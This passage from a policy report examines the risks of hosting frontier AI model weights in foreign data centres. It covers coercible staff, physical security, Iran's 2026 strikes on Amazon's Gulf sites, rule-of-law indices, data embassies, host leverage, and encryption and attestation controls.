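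American prosecutors mostly catch people in America, so these cases include few insiders abroad and do not show that home-country staff are as risky as local staff at a foreign site. But the objection is right that a nationality rule leaves much of the danger in place. If 20 of 100 employees are five times as likely as the rest to betray the developer because a hostile state can threaten their families, replacing those 20 with people at ordinary risk cuts the total risk by 44%. More than half the risk remains, even though this example assumes the rule picks exactly the right people, which a passport check would not do.

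An employee's vulnerability to coercion depends on what a government can do to them, and an employer can assess that without doubting their loyalty. The relevant facts are where employees and their close relatives live, who can cancel their residence permits, and where their property is. An American engineer who has settled in the host country with her children may be easier to threaten than a host-country citizen who emigrated with his whole family.

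ProPublica describes the American law of December 2025 as covering anyone based in the listed countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors, describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even under American supervision. A citizenship test would exclude a Chinese citizen in Seattle with no family in China but admit an American in Shanghai whom the Chinese police can detain, which is the wrong result if the concern is coercion.

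A separate Justice Department rule on bulk personal data comes closer to measuring exposure. Davis Polk's *DOJ finalizes rule restricting sensitive data transfers to countries of concern* explains that the rule applies to foreign people located in six countries, and to foreign companies located there or owned by residents of those countries. Koley Jessen's *New Federal Efforts Aim to Restrict Access to Sensitive Data* says that companies may still employ such people if they meet set security requirements, such as access controls and encryption.

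Judging exposure is still somewhat unfair, because questions about relatives in the host country will fall mostly on people who come from there, and an employer could end up with a nationality ban in effect. Broad bans can also shut out a developer's own engineers, as the American order to Anthropic did in June 2026. A developer can reduce both problems by limiting what a person can do alone instead of withdrawing the job offer. For example, an engineer with parents in the host country could keep working on the model while two colleagues elsewhere control the keys. This also protects the engineer, since a government gains little by threatening someone who cannot deliver the weights.

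## Physical protection and exposure to attack

Physical protection, the fourth criterion, covers attacks that do not need an employee's help. Intruders may get in and steal or tamper with machines, or an enemy may destroy the whole site. Each danger calls for different defences, such as fences and delivery checks against intruders and air defences against drones.

### Theft and destruction

Intruders threaten the secrecy and integrity of the weights. A stolen disk is of little use if its files are encrypted, and working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so an unplugged server rarely yields a decrypted model. A skilled intruder would do better to leave the machine running and attach a device that reads the data, or to replace a part with an altered one that allows access later.

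Ordinary thieves may want the chips rather than the weights. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, while some larger ones are much harder to steal. A developer that finds chips missing should still check whether the thieves also tried to steal the weights.

Destroying a foreign site mainly threatens availability. If a missile hits the site, a developer with a copy of the weights at home loses machines but not the model. The resulting power cut even helps protect secrecy for a while, because it clears the machines' memory.

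The aftermath of an attack is more dangerous for secrecy than the attack itself. Staff evacuate, electronic locks may release so that people can escape, and cameras may go dark. Unvetted firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews walk through the halls. Repair contractors may hurry to install replacement parts without the usual checks. A disk that its owner has written off may still be readable in a laboratory.

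The emergency plan for a site that holds model weights should say who will guard the site after an attack and who will count the disks before any wreckage is removed. The developer should cancel the site's keys immediately and should not trust any machine that outsiders could have touched until its own staff have inspected it.

### Norms for a secure site

Data centres have long had high fences, controlled entry and cameras to protect against spies and saboteurs on the ground (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A site that holds frontier weights needs stricter versions of these measures, and the owner needs a way to check them.

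A site should have successive barriers, typically a fence, the building's walls, the doors of the computer hall and a locked cage around the machines, because each one slows intruders down. If the barriers delay intruders for 12 minutes after the first alarm and armed police take 20 minutes to arrive, the intruders have 8 minutes with the machines unless guards on site can stop them. An assessor should ask for both times and for the results of a drill.

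Who commands the armed guards matters as much as how many there are. Many countries restrict who may carry guns, so the guards may be police officers or employees of a firm licensed by the interior ministry. Such guards may be very good at stopping burglars but still let in the host's intelligence service. One remedy is to have the host's guards secure the outer fence while the developer's staff control the inner doors, and to send camera footage directly to the developer's home country.

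Visitors should come by appointment, leave phones and storage devices outside, and stay with an escort who understands the work they are doing. Lorries should unload outside the secure area. Guards should search people and vehicles on the way out as well as in, since a disk fits in a coat pocket.

Staff need to inspect new hardware before anyone connects it. They can compare serial numbers, photographs and firmware (a machine's built-in software) with the manufacturer's records, and take some machines apart. But spot checks can easily miss a few altered machines. If an intelligence service has altered 5 servers out of 10,000 and inspectors open 200 at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding one. Keeping shipments sealed and watched from the factory onward gives the developer more protection than inspection does.

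Drives fail routinely at any large site, and suppliers often want them back under warranty. A drive that has held weights should never leave the site intact. Two people should watch a machine shred it there and record its serial number.

The owner of the weights needs the right to audit the site. Its inspectors should be able to arrive unannounced, read the door logs and hire people to attempt a break-in. An operator's annual certificate is a poor substitute because the operator chooses and pays the auditor.

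### Standards and the levels they support

Several published standards cover parts of this list. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, includes controls on physical entry and equipment disposal. SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about a company's controls, cover similar measures. The European standard EN 50600 and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237, cover data centre design and sort the areas inside a data centre into protection classes. NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security controls, includes visitor records and checks on deliveries. A companion guide, NIST SP 800-88, explains how to wipe or destroy drives.

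Intelligence Community Directive 705, the strictest of the well-known public rules, governs rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. For rooms abroad, its technical specifications also cover who does the construction and how materials reach the site.

None of these standards refers to RAND's security levels, so the matches below are estimates based on what each one covers.

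| Standard | Level its physical measures plausibly support |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 | SL2 |
| EN 50600, ISO/IEC 22237 | SL2, or SL3 with the strictest protection classes around the machines |
| NIST SP 800-53, with its controls for high-impact systems | SL3 |
| Directive 705 | SL4, and part of what SL5 needs |

To reach any level, a site also needs that level's digital and staffing measures. Directive 705 assumes that the American government controls the room, so a host country would have to accept that control on its own soil. None of these standards requires a commercial data centre to withstand a missile.

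### What only the host state can provide

A developer can pay for walls and guards, but it depends on the host for police, air defence, customs and visas. Private companies are generally not allowed to shoot down aircraft or jam radio signals, so the host's forces have to protect the airspace or authorise somebody else to do it. Customs officers can open sealed crates of servers, and if they insist on doing so without the developer's staff present, the developer can no longer be sure that nobody has tampered with the contents. The host can also make a right to audit worthless by refusing visas to the inspectors.

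The host has particular power over a data centre in an emergency. When one in the UAE caught fire in March 2026, the fire department shut off its power and generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn them back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Nothing suggests that the authorities abused this power, but the shutdown shows that a host can take control of a foreign company's data centre for a reason as sensible as fire safety.

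A written agreement can settle much of this in advance by setting a maximum police response time, allowing the developer's staff to attend customs checks, giving named inspectors standing visas and guaranteeing the owner a place on any salvage crew. It cannot rule out a missile strike on the site, and Brookings makes the same point about agreements with host states generally. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, leaves open whether governments should mandate physical protection for foreign companies' data centres, and what the companies would owe in return.

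### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, when it struck nearby. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

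AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back each other up if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, which was more than this kind of backup could handle. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

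AWS first estimated that the outage would last several hours, then at least a day, 404 Media reported. By 3 March it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran struck an AWS facility in Bahrain again on 1 April and started a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss of a second Bahraini zone that month took the whole region offline.

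On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

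Iran has claimed more damage than AWS has confirmed. In April its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai as well as Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July it claimed to have destroyed the core of Amazon's Bahrain site. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports a July hit as fact, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation on AWS's status page. Even the unconfirmed claims are good evidence that Iran wants to hit American companies' data centres in the Gulf.

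### Iran's reasons

Kahn reports that the Fars news agency said Iran hit the Bahrain site to find out what role such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The IRGC described its April strikes as a response to the killing of Iranians, and the July attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant.

The military explanation has some basis. Kahn notes that the American armed forces run some of their work on AWS, and that several news organisations reported their use of Anthropic's Claude during the strikes on Iran. But nobody has shown that any of this work ran in the Gulf. US rules require cloud companies to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless specially authorised, according to a Georgia Tech article. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work.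 It suggests that Iran also wanted to deter investors, deplete its neighbours' air defences and disrupt daily life.

The laws of war give data centres little protection in practice. A purely civilian site is not a lawful target, but one that also serves an army can be if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker can hardly tell which sites serve an army, because cloud companies do not publish who uses which building and can move work between buildings. A developer could keep every military customer off a foreign site and still lose it to an enemy who assumed it had some. Frontier models make this problem worse because armed forces also want them.

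### The threat to Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt data centre complex that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners, as the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus. On 3 April, the IRGC's Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari released a video that opened on a blurred satellite view of the site and then switched to sharp night-vision footage, according to The Next Web (2026). Its caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Iran threatened to strike the complex if the United States attacked Iranian power plants.

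Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the list included the Emirati company G42 as well as Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, so local ownership does not keep a site from being targeted. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Iran had extended its target list to 29 technology facilities in four countries.

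In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The report relies on six unnamed people, including an American official and industry executives. The original plan was for a single ten-square-mile campus. Four of the sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead, and officials were considering putting some of them underground.

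Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and north-east. Three sources said the redesign also includes electronic jamming equipment and interceptors for drones and missiles, and another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at its present site with some added protection.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security and resilience standards. This does not contradict the sources, since the first phase can continue on schedule while officials rethink the other four gigawatts. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or what the changes would cost. An assessor should treat the network as a likely intention and give the UAE credit only for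 protections that inspectors can see.

### Judging exposure to attack

Distance from a likely enemy gives defenders more warning and puts a site beyond the reach of some weapons. The assessor has to compare that distance with the range of the enemy's weapons. Iran's can reach every Gulf capital. The assessor also has to estimate the chance of war over the life of the building. A country with a 2% chance of war each year has about a 26% chance of at least one war in 15 years, if the years are independent.

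A nearby military base may bring air defences, but it also attracts attacks. Two people confirmed to Reuters that Stargate UAE, whose location had not been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. The first damage in Bahrain came from a strike near Amazon's building, so a strike aimed at a neighbour can also damage a site. A good location is therefore far from bases, ports and refineries. Its safety does not depend on secrecy, because a complex of this size is hard to hide from satellites.

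Air defence reduces the danger but does not remove it. According to Emirati figures reported by 404 Media, Iran had fired 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones at the UAE by early March. If defences stopped 95% of 540 drones, 27 would still get through; if they stopped 99%, about five would. Two direct hits disabled two Amazon sites. The host must also share its interceptors among cities, airports and bases, and may run short of them in a long war.

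Strong walls do not protect a data centre's cooling units and generators, which usually stand outside. An attacker can shut down the computers by destroying enough of this equipment. Brookings doubts that hardening a site would reliably protect it against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on its power supply.

The ability to erase weights remotely matters most if soldiers might capture the site or salvage crews might reach its disks. The quickest method is to destroy the decryption keys, which leaves only unreadable files. But an attack may cut the connection that carries the order. A safer design makes the machines lose access automatically unless the home country keeps renewing it, although a long connection failure would then cause an unnecessary shutdown. A false alarm would interrupt service, but the developer would keep the weights if it had another copy. The developer should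 decide in advance who may give the order and should practise giving it.

The harm from losing a site depends on how much spare capacity the developer has elsewhere. That capacity has to be in another country, since two Emirati zones failed at once. Amazon's customers mostly needed their data back, whereas a developer already has its weights at home and needs chips to run them. Chips are scarce, and no developer keeps a gigawatt of them idle in case of war. A realistic test is whether the developer could serve its most important users from other sites within a few hours and let less urgent work wait. During training, the developer should regularly copy the unfinished model home. With daily copies, a strike destroys at most a day's progress, though the run may stop for months while the developer finds other machines.

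Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to achieve its aims and that it is misguided to conclude the strikes have made the Gulf unsuitable for AI. Just Security, writing after Washington eased chip exports to the UAE in July, is less optimistic about the economics. Assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The insurance alone would cost $150 million a year on a $30 billion project.

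Investors can price the risk of attack, which is mostly commercial for an inference site with good backups. The danger to national security is greater if armed forces or essential services depend on the site, or if the home state is obliged to defend it. War also makes it easier to steal the weights, because strangers enter damaged buildings and the host's army has a reason to take charge.

### Dispersal and the number of places to guard

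Spreading a campus over several sites makes it harder to destroy, but it gives thieves more places to try. Suppose that an enemy has a 20% chance of destroying any given site during a war, and that intruders have a 3% chance of stealing the weights from any site that holds them. A single campus then has a 20% chance of total loss and a 3% chance of theft. With five sites, each holding a full copy, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.03%, if the risks are independent, while the chance of at least one theft rises to 14%. (The average share of capacity lost is 20% in both cases. Dispersal prevents a total loss but doesn't reduce the expected damage.)

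Assuming that attacks on different sites are independent makes dispersal look safer than it is, because a country at war may be attacked everywhere at once. Iran damaged three Amazon sites in two countries on the same day. The risks of theft are also linked, since the same guard company or hardware supplier may serve every site. Dispersal also leaves fewer skilled guards and inspectors for each site, and every extra site adds local staff, deliveries and failed drives to manage.

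A developer can keep much of the benefit by dispersing the computers more widely than the weights. If only two of the five sites hold the frontier model and the other three run ordinary cloud services or open-weight models, the chance of theft is about 6% and the chance of losing both copies in the country is 4%. The other three can serve as reserves if they have suitable chips and pass the same inspections. The developer would send them the weights only when it needed those sites.

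Building underground reduces the conflict between protecting against bombing and keeping out intruders. A hall inside a mountain with two guarded tunnels is harder to bomb than a building in the desert, and harder to enter unseen. It still needs power and cooling from outside, and the owner's inspectors still have to get in.

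## Rule of law and whether promises bind

The fifth criterion, rule of law, concerns whether anything makes the host keep its promises. These include visas for inspectors, a place at customs checks, a fast police response and the safeguards in its surveillance statutes. A company needs to be able to refuse an improper order without ruinous penalties and to get a hearing before someone the government does not control. It also needs the government to obey the ruling if the company wins.

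A company is protected in a dispute only if refusals, hearings and obedience to rulings all work, so their probabilities multiply. If each works 80% of the time, independently, the company is protected in only about half of its disputes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). A country that scores 95% on both refusals and hearings but obeys only 30% of the rulings against it averages 73%, yet it protects the company in just 27% of disputes. Published indices mostly take averages, so they can make such a country look much safer than it is.

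### How the main indices work

The World Justice Project, an American non-profit, ranks 143 countries and jurisdictions on the rule of law. According to its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025), it sends questionnaires to lawyers and academics every year and gets about 29 replies per country. It also polls the public every few years, usually 1,000 people. Researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them into 44 sub-factors, then into eight factors and an overall score.

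Four of the sub-factors bear directly on model weights. They measure whether courts limit the government in practice, whether civil justice is free of improper government influence, whether it is effectively enforced, and whether the state expropriates property only by lawful process and with adequate compensation. The enforcement sub-factor covers civil justice in general, so a country could score well by enforcing judgments between private parties, such as landlords and tenants, even if ministers ignore judgments against themselves.

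*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) describes six World Bank measures that combine data from 35 existing sources and cover more than 200 economies, including Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, which the World Justice Project leaves out. But the rule-of-law measure mixes the quality of courts and contract enforcement with policing and crime. The World Bank encourages users to look at the separate indicators behind its measures.

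V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, usually has about five experts answer each question about a country. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who grade more harshly than others. The V-Dem question closest to what a developer needs to know is how often the government complies with important high court decisions it dislikes. Other questions cover the independence of judges and the security of private property.

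All three organisations estimate the error in their scores. V-Dem publishes a range around each score, and the World Bank publishes a standard error. The World Justice Project repeatedly draws random samples from its respondents to see how much the scores change. By a rough calculation, if experts' answers about a country typically differ from their average by 0.2, 29 replies give a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. If only ten of the experts know enough to answer a question about courts, the margin is about 0.12.

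The public polls reduce this error for the questions they cover, but a few date back to 2011, and the one for China, from 2018, surveyed 508 people in three cities. Margins of error do not account for mistakes that respondents share, such as those of commercial lawyers who have never taken a case against the security services.

### Scores for six hosts

The table gives overall scores from the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* for six countries that host AI data centres or plan to, with the United States for comparison.

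| Country | Score | Rank of 143 | Change in score since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.89 | 2 | −0.2% |
| United Kingdom | 0.78 | 14 | −0.1% |
| Japan | 0.78 | 15 | −0.3% |
| United States | 0.68 | 27 | −2.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.64 | 37 | +0.7% |
| Malaysia | 0.57 | 56 | 0.0% |
| India | 0.49 | 86 | −1.7% |

The 2026 edition came out on 21 October. Norway is again second, according to *Auktoritarism är inte längre en trend* (Säfvelin, 2026). LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) puts Britain 18th but marks that rank as unconfirmed. Britain's score is 0.78 in both years, so a fall of four places may mean very little.

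The UAE is 0.04 behind the United States, well within the rough margin above, but its gap with Norway is much too large to be noise.

Other overall measures rank the UAE similarly. HistorySaid's *United Arab Emirates Highest Rule of Law*, which compiles World Bank data, ranks it 43rd, and the International Property Rights Index ranks it 32nd of 125. Ratings of its courts differ. The World Justice Project (2024) ranked the UAE 28th of 142 for civil justice, while the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of Economic Freedom* (2026) scores it below average for judicial effectiveness and above average for property rights. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) states that all executive, legislative and judicial authority "ultimately rests with the seven hereditary rulers".

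These judgements can all be right if Emirati courts handle ordinary commercial cases well but cannot restrain the rulers. The World Justice Project's factor rankings fit this explanation. For civil justice, Britain ranked 21st in 2025 and the UAE 28th in 2024. For constraints on government powers, Britain was 10th and the UAE 50th. The UAE was 11th for order and security, which raises its overall score but has little to do with whether a company can refuse an order from a ministry.

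An assessor should therefore use the sub-scores on courts and government power rather than the overall rank. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *International IP Index* (2026), which ranks the UAE 27th of 55 economies, has a category for trade secrets, but trade secret law does little to restrain a government.

### Contracts and treaties

A developer can try to make up for weak courts in the host country by agreeing in its contract with the operator to settle disputes through private arbitration in London or Singapore. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which commits their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, so the winner can pursue the loser's assets in many countries.

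This works quite well for unpaid bills and broken service guarantees, but less well when the government gives the operator an order. The government is not a party to the contract, and local law may excuse an operator that complies, as Australia's does for voluntary requests. If the government does sign, the developer should ask it to waive its immunity, since a state can otherwise shield much of its property from creditors.

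Arbitrators mostly award money, and the value of a stolen copy of the weights is very hard to prove. The parties can avoid having to prove it by agreeing in advance on a sum payable for any unauthorised access, guaranteed by a bank outside the host country. This might deter an operator motivated by profit, but a government that wants the model for its armed forces may be willing to pay.

Investment treaties go further, because they bind the host state itself. Each state typically promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. An investor can usually take the host to international arbitration without going through the host's courts. The United States has had such a treaty with Bahrain since 2001, but had none with Saudi Arabia or the UAE as of 2025. Where there is no treaty, some American companies invest through a subsidiary in a country that has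 one with the host.

It is unclear whether secretly copying weights counts as expropriation, since the owner still has them. The owner might have a stronger claim that the host destroyed the weights' value as a secret. Many treaties also exempt measures for a state's essential security, which is the most likely reason for taking a frontier model. Even an owner who wins may not be paid. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, and the shareholders were still trying to seize Russian assets more than ten years later.

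Agreements between governments have stronger backing, because the home state can respond to a breach by stopping chip exports or military cooperation. (Companies can also involve governments in their contracts, as Microsoft and G42 did with their assurance agreement.) But the home state decides whether to enforce the promise, and it may overlook a breach if it needs the host's air bases.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

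A data embassy is a data centre that one state hosts and another controls, with some of the legal protection of a diplomatic mission. Luxembourg and Estonia signed the first such agreement on 20 June 2017, so that Estonia could keep its government running if an attack destroyed its servers at home. Luxembourg's parliament received the agreement for approval that September as *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017).

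The agreement defines *force majeure*, which excuses a party from its obligations, as an unforeseeable event that is beyond the parties' control, is not due to their error or negligence, and prevents them from fulfilling an obligation. A flood could qualify, but a new Luxembourg surveillance law hardly could, because Luxembourg controls its own legislation.

Article 2 requires Luxembourg to supply premises "in full working condition" for hosting Estonian data and information systems, lease them to Estonia at an agreed cost, and admit Estonia's authorised representative. This gives Estonia a claim if the power or cooling fails, though Estonia still depends on Luxembourg to supply both.

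Article 3 of Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg makes the premises inviolable. No Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter or access the data without Estonia's approval (Euronews, 2019), so a warrant from a Luxembourg judge would not be enough. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives ordinary embassies the same protection from entry and makes them immune from search, requisition and seizure to pay a debt.

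The land under an embassy remains the host's territory and the host's law applies there, but the host has given up the right to enforce that law inside without permission. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews of Estonia's data embassy that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction", which is a common description of embassies but legally too strong. A host that broke its promise by enforcing its law inside without permission would face a diplomatic dispute with another state, and the data's owner would depend on its own government to pursue the dispute.

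Luxembourg's e-embassy agreement with Estonia would not protect a private company's weights, because it covers Estonian data and information systems. *E-embassies in Luxembourg* (luxembourg.public.lu) describes the country's only other e-embassy, which Monaco opened in July 2021 and which also holds a state's data. An American developer could get similar protection only if the US government negotiated it and probably took formal responsibility for the site. That would make the company's data centre an arm of the American state and perhaps a more attractive target.

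### Bahrain's law and Saudi Arabia's draft

Under Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, data that a foreign customer stores with a cloud provider in Bahrain is governed by the law of the customer's state, and that state's courts have jurisdiction over it. The Bahraini cabinet decides which foreign states qualify.

The decree covers companies as well as governments, so it could plausibly apply to weights that an American developer keeps with a cloud provider. But a developer that owns and runs its own site might not count as a cloud customer. The decree is also ordinary domestic law, so Bahrain can amend it without another country's consent, whereas Luxembourg would have to break or renegotiate its agreement with Estonia.

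Saudi Arabia proposed a broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, released for consultation on 14 April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that the law would create data embassies, governed by foreign law, for the data, applications, infrastructure and services of "a foreign entity". That list would easily cover model weights.

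Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three types of hub, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). A "guest country" would be the sole operator of a Private Hub. An Extended Hub would have a commercial operator but follow the guest country's law, under an agreement between the two governments. In a Virtual Hub, a local provider would store customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

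A private developer could use the second or third type. O'Connell, in *KSA*, reads the draft as a reassurance to technology providers as well as foreign governments. Under either type, the Saudi government would first have to accept the developer's home state. Applying American law to an American company's weights would add little risk, since American authorities can reach the company anyway. The Virtual Hub would still leave the machines with a local provider, and the Saudi government could pressure that provider's staff whatever law applied.

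No company can rely on the draft law yet. According to Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, the final text had not been published by December 2025, and the law would take effect only 60 days after publication. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as still under review in June 2026.

### From strong courts to safe weights

Supporters of hosting weights in countries like Norway or Britain can argue that strong courts make promises binding and that binding promises keep weights safe, and both claims are partly true.

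Legislators can change the law that courts enforce, so a company can win compensation before independent judges and still not receive it. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed compensation, but Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which cancelled the debt retroactively. Constitutional protection of property makes such laws harder to pass, but constitutions rarely mention trade secrets.

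A country's courts may also weaken during the life of a data centre. According to the World Justice Project (2025), courts' ability to limit the government declined in 61% of countries in 2025. Hungary's overall rule-of-law score fell 2% in one year. At that rate, a country starting at Britain's score of 0.78 would fall to about 0.58 after 15 years, roughly Malaysia's current score.

A government can suspend a promise during an emergency without repealing it. In Britain, the government can confiscate property under emergency regulations before Parliament has voted on them. Judges in most countries are also reluctant to second-guess a government during a war.

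Courts protect least against covert action, because they can hear only cases that somebody brings. If 70% of the risk from a host government came from secret theft and 30% from open demands, courts that blocked nine in ten improper demands would reduce the total risk by only 27%. Strong courts may also deter officials from ordering a secret theft, but Switzerland's courts did nothing about Crypto AG while the operation stayed hidden.

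Even so, courts protect a developer more than this arithmetic suggests. A government that must pass a law or apply to a judge usually takes days or months and often has to act in public, while a developer can destroy its decryption keys in minutes. The delay helps only if the developer learns of the threat and can legally remove the weights, so a contract should guarantee the right to withdraw a model at any time. Secrecy orders remove much of this advantage, as do rules like Britain's against reducing the ability to assist the government during a review.

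### Interest as a substitute for law

The rival view is that self-interest binds a government better than law does. A host that wants more data centres will not steal from the first one, whatever the quality of its courts, because other developers would stay away and the developer's home state would cut off chips. The Saudi draft law offers some support for this view. Analysts told Computer Weekly in 2025 that the law would help the kingdom get chips then under American export restrictions. If the analysts were right, Saudi Arabia was offering to limit its own authority because it wanted the business.

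The deterrence test for an allied intelligence service also applies to a host, which would lose future business if caught stealing weights. Suppose that a host gains $1 billion a year from AI data centres and values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's. Its future income, starting next year, is then worth $9 billion today. If the chance of getting caught is 30%, the expected loss from stealing is $2.7 billion (30% of $9 billion), so the host has no reason to steal a copy worth less than that to it.

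If the host expects the developer to leave after three years, the future income is worth only about $2.4 billion, and stealing the weights is profitable if a copy is worth more than $0.7 billion. The host's incentive to keep its promises is therefore weakest near the end of the relationship. This incentive can also fail suddenly, because a war or a change of ruler may make the government care much less about future investment.

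The host's incentives also depend heavily on the chance of detection. If the host locks the developer out of the building, everybody knows at once, so the whole $9 billion is at stake. The host's self-interest therefore protects the developer's use of a site much better than it protects the secrecy of the weights. The law also protects use better than secrecy, since a lockout gives the developer something to take to court. A host that scores well on both self-interest and law may still be tempted to steal the weights if it expects nobody to notice.

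### Leverage after the building goes up

Before construction, the developer can choose among several countries competing for its money. Afterwards, it cannot move the buildings and power lines. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in the 1970s as the "obsolescing bargain", in which a foreign investor's position weakens once it has sunk its money into a mine or an oil field, and the host then demands better terms.

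The host's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving. If 30% of the developer's computing capacity is in one country and it has spare capacity elsewhere equal to 10% of the total, it would lose 20% of its capacity by leaving abruptly. The host can demand anything that would hurt the developer less than that. It might ask for lower prices, priority for its own ministries, or a special copy of the model on government machines. A developer that agrees to provide the copy has given up control of the weights without any theft, broken promise or order that a court could review.

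Unlike an oil field, an AI data centre needs new chips every few years to stay modern. Computer Weekly reported that the first Saudi purchase of Nvidia's advanced chips was for 18,000, out of "several hundred thousand" planned over five years. Because deliveries come in stages, the home state can withhold later ones if the host misbehaves. This leverage weakens if the host can buy comparable chips elsewhere, or if another developer is willing to take over the building.

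A developer can limit the host's leverage by keeping no more capacity in any one country than it could replace from spare capacity elsewhere. In the example above, that would mean cutting the country's share from 30% to 10%. But the host would then have less business to lose by cheating.

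## Technical controls that reduce reliance on the host

Law and self-interest don't reliably stop a host from secretly copying weights, so engineers try to design sites where officials couldn't get a usable model even if they gave the operator orders or entered the building. Current technology protects weights well in storage but much less well in use.

### A protected deployment

The developer first encrypts the weights at home and sends only the encrypted file abroad. The key stays in the home state, in a tamper-resistant device that releases it only under set rules. (Apple gave up this protection for its Chinese iCloud users when it moved their keys to China.)

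Attestation lets the developer check a server's hardware and software remotely before releasing the decryption key. The server's main processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a secret key inside the chip, and a certificate from the chip's maker confirms that the chip is genuine. The GPUs, which do most of an AI model's calculations, produce a similar report. A computer in the home state compares both reports with the expected values and sends the decryption key only if they match.

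Attestation also makes secrecy orders less effective. If the host orders the operator to alter the software and forbids it from telling anyone, the measurement changes and the home computer does not send the key. The developer can then withhold the weights, even though it does not learn why the measurement changed.

The machine then decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the operator's administrators and operating system cannot read. On Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, encryption also covers the links between the main processor and the GPUs and between the GPUs in a server.

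Confidential computing now slows inference only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight GPUs. It reduced output by about 1–3% for well-configured inference, 10–13% for training, and 30–40% in poor configurations. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

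Asad and Grunseid also left out connections between servers, as did *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a similar study of Blackwell. The eight GPUs they tested together have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least two such servers. The largest models therefore depend on links whose protection neither study measured.

The last step is to make access expire, as is done at a site prepared for armed attack. The machines erase the decrypted weights unless a computer in the home country regularly renews the key, for example every 15 minutes. This erasure works only if the machines run as designed, so it won't protect the weights if the host has already broken the machines' security.

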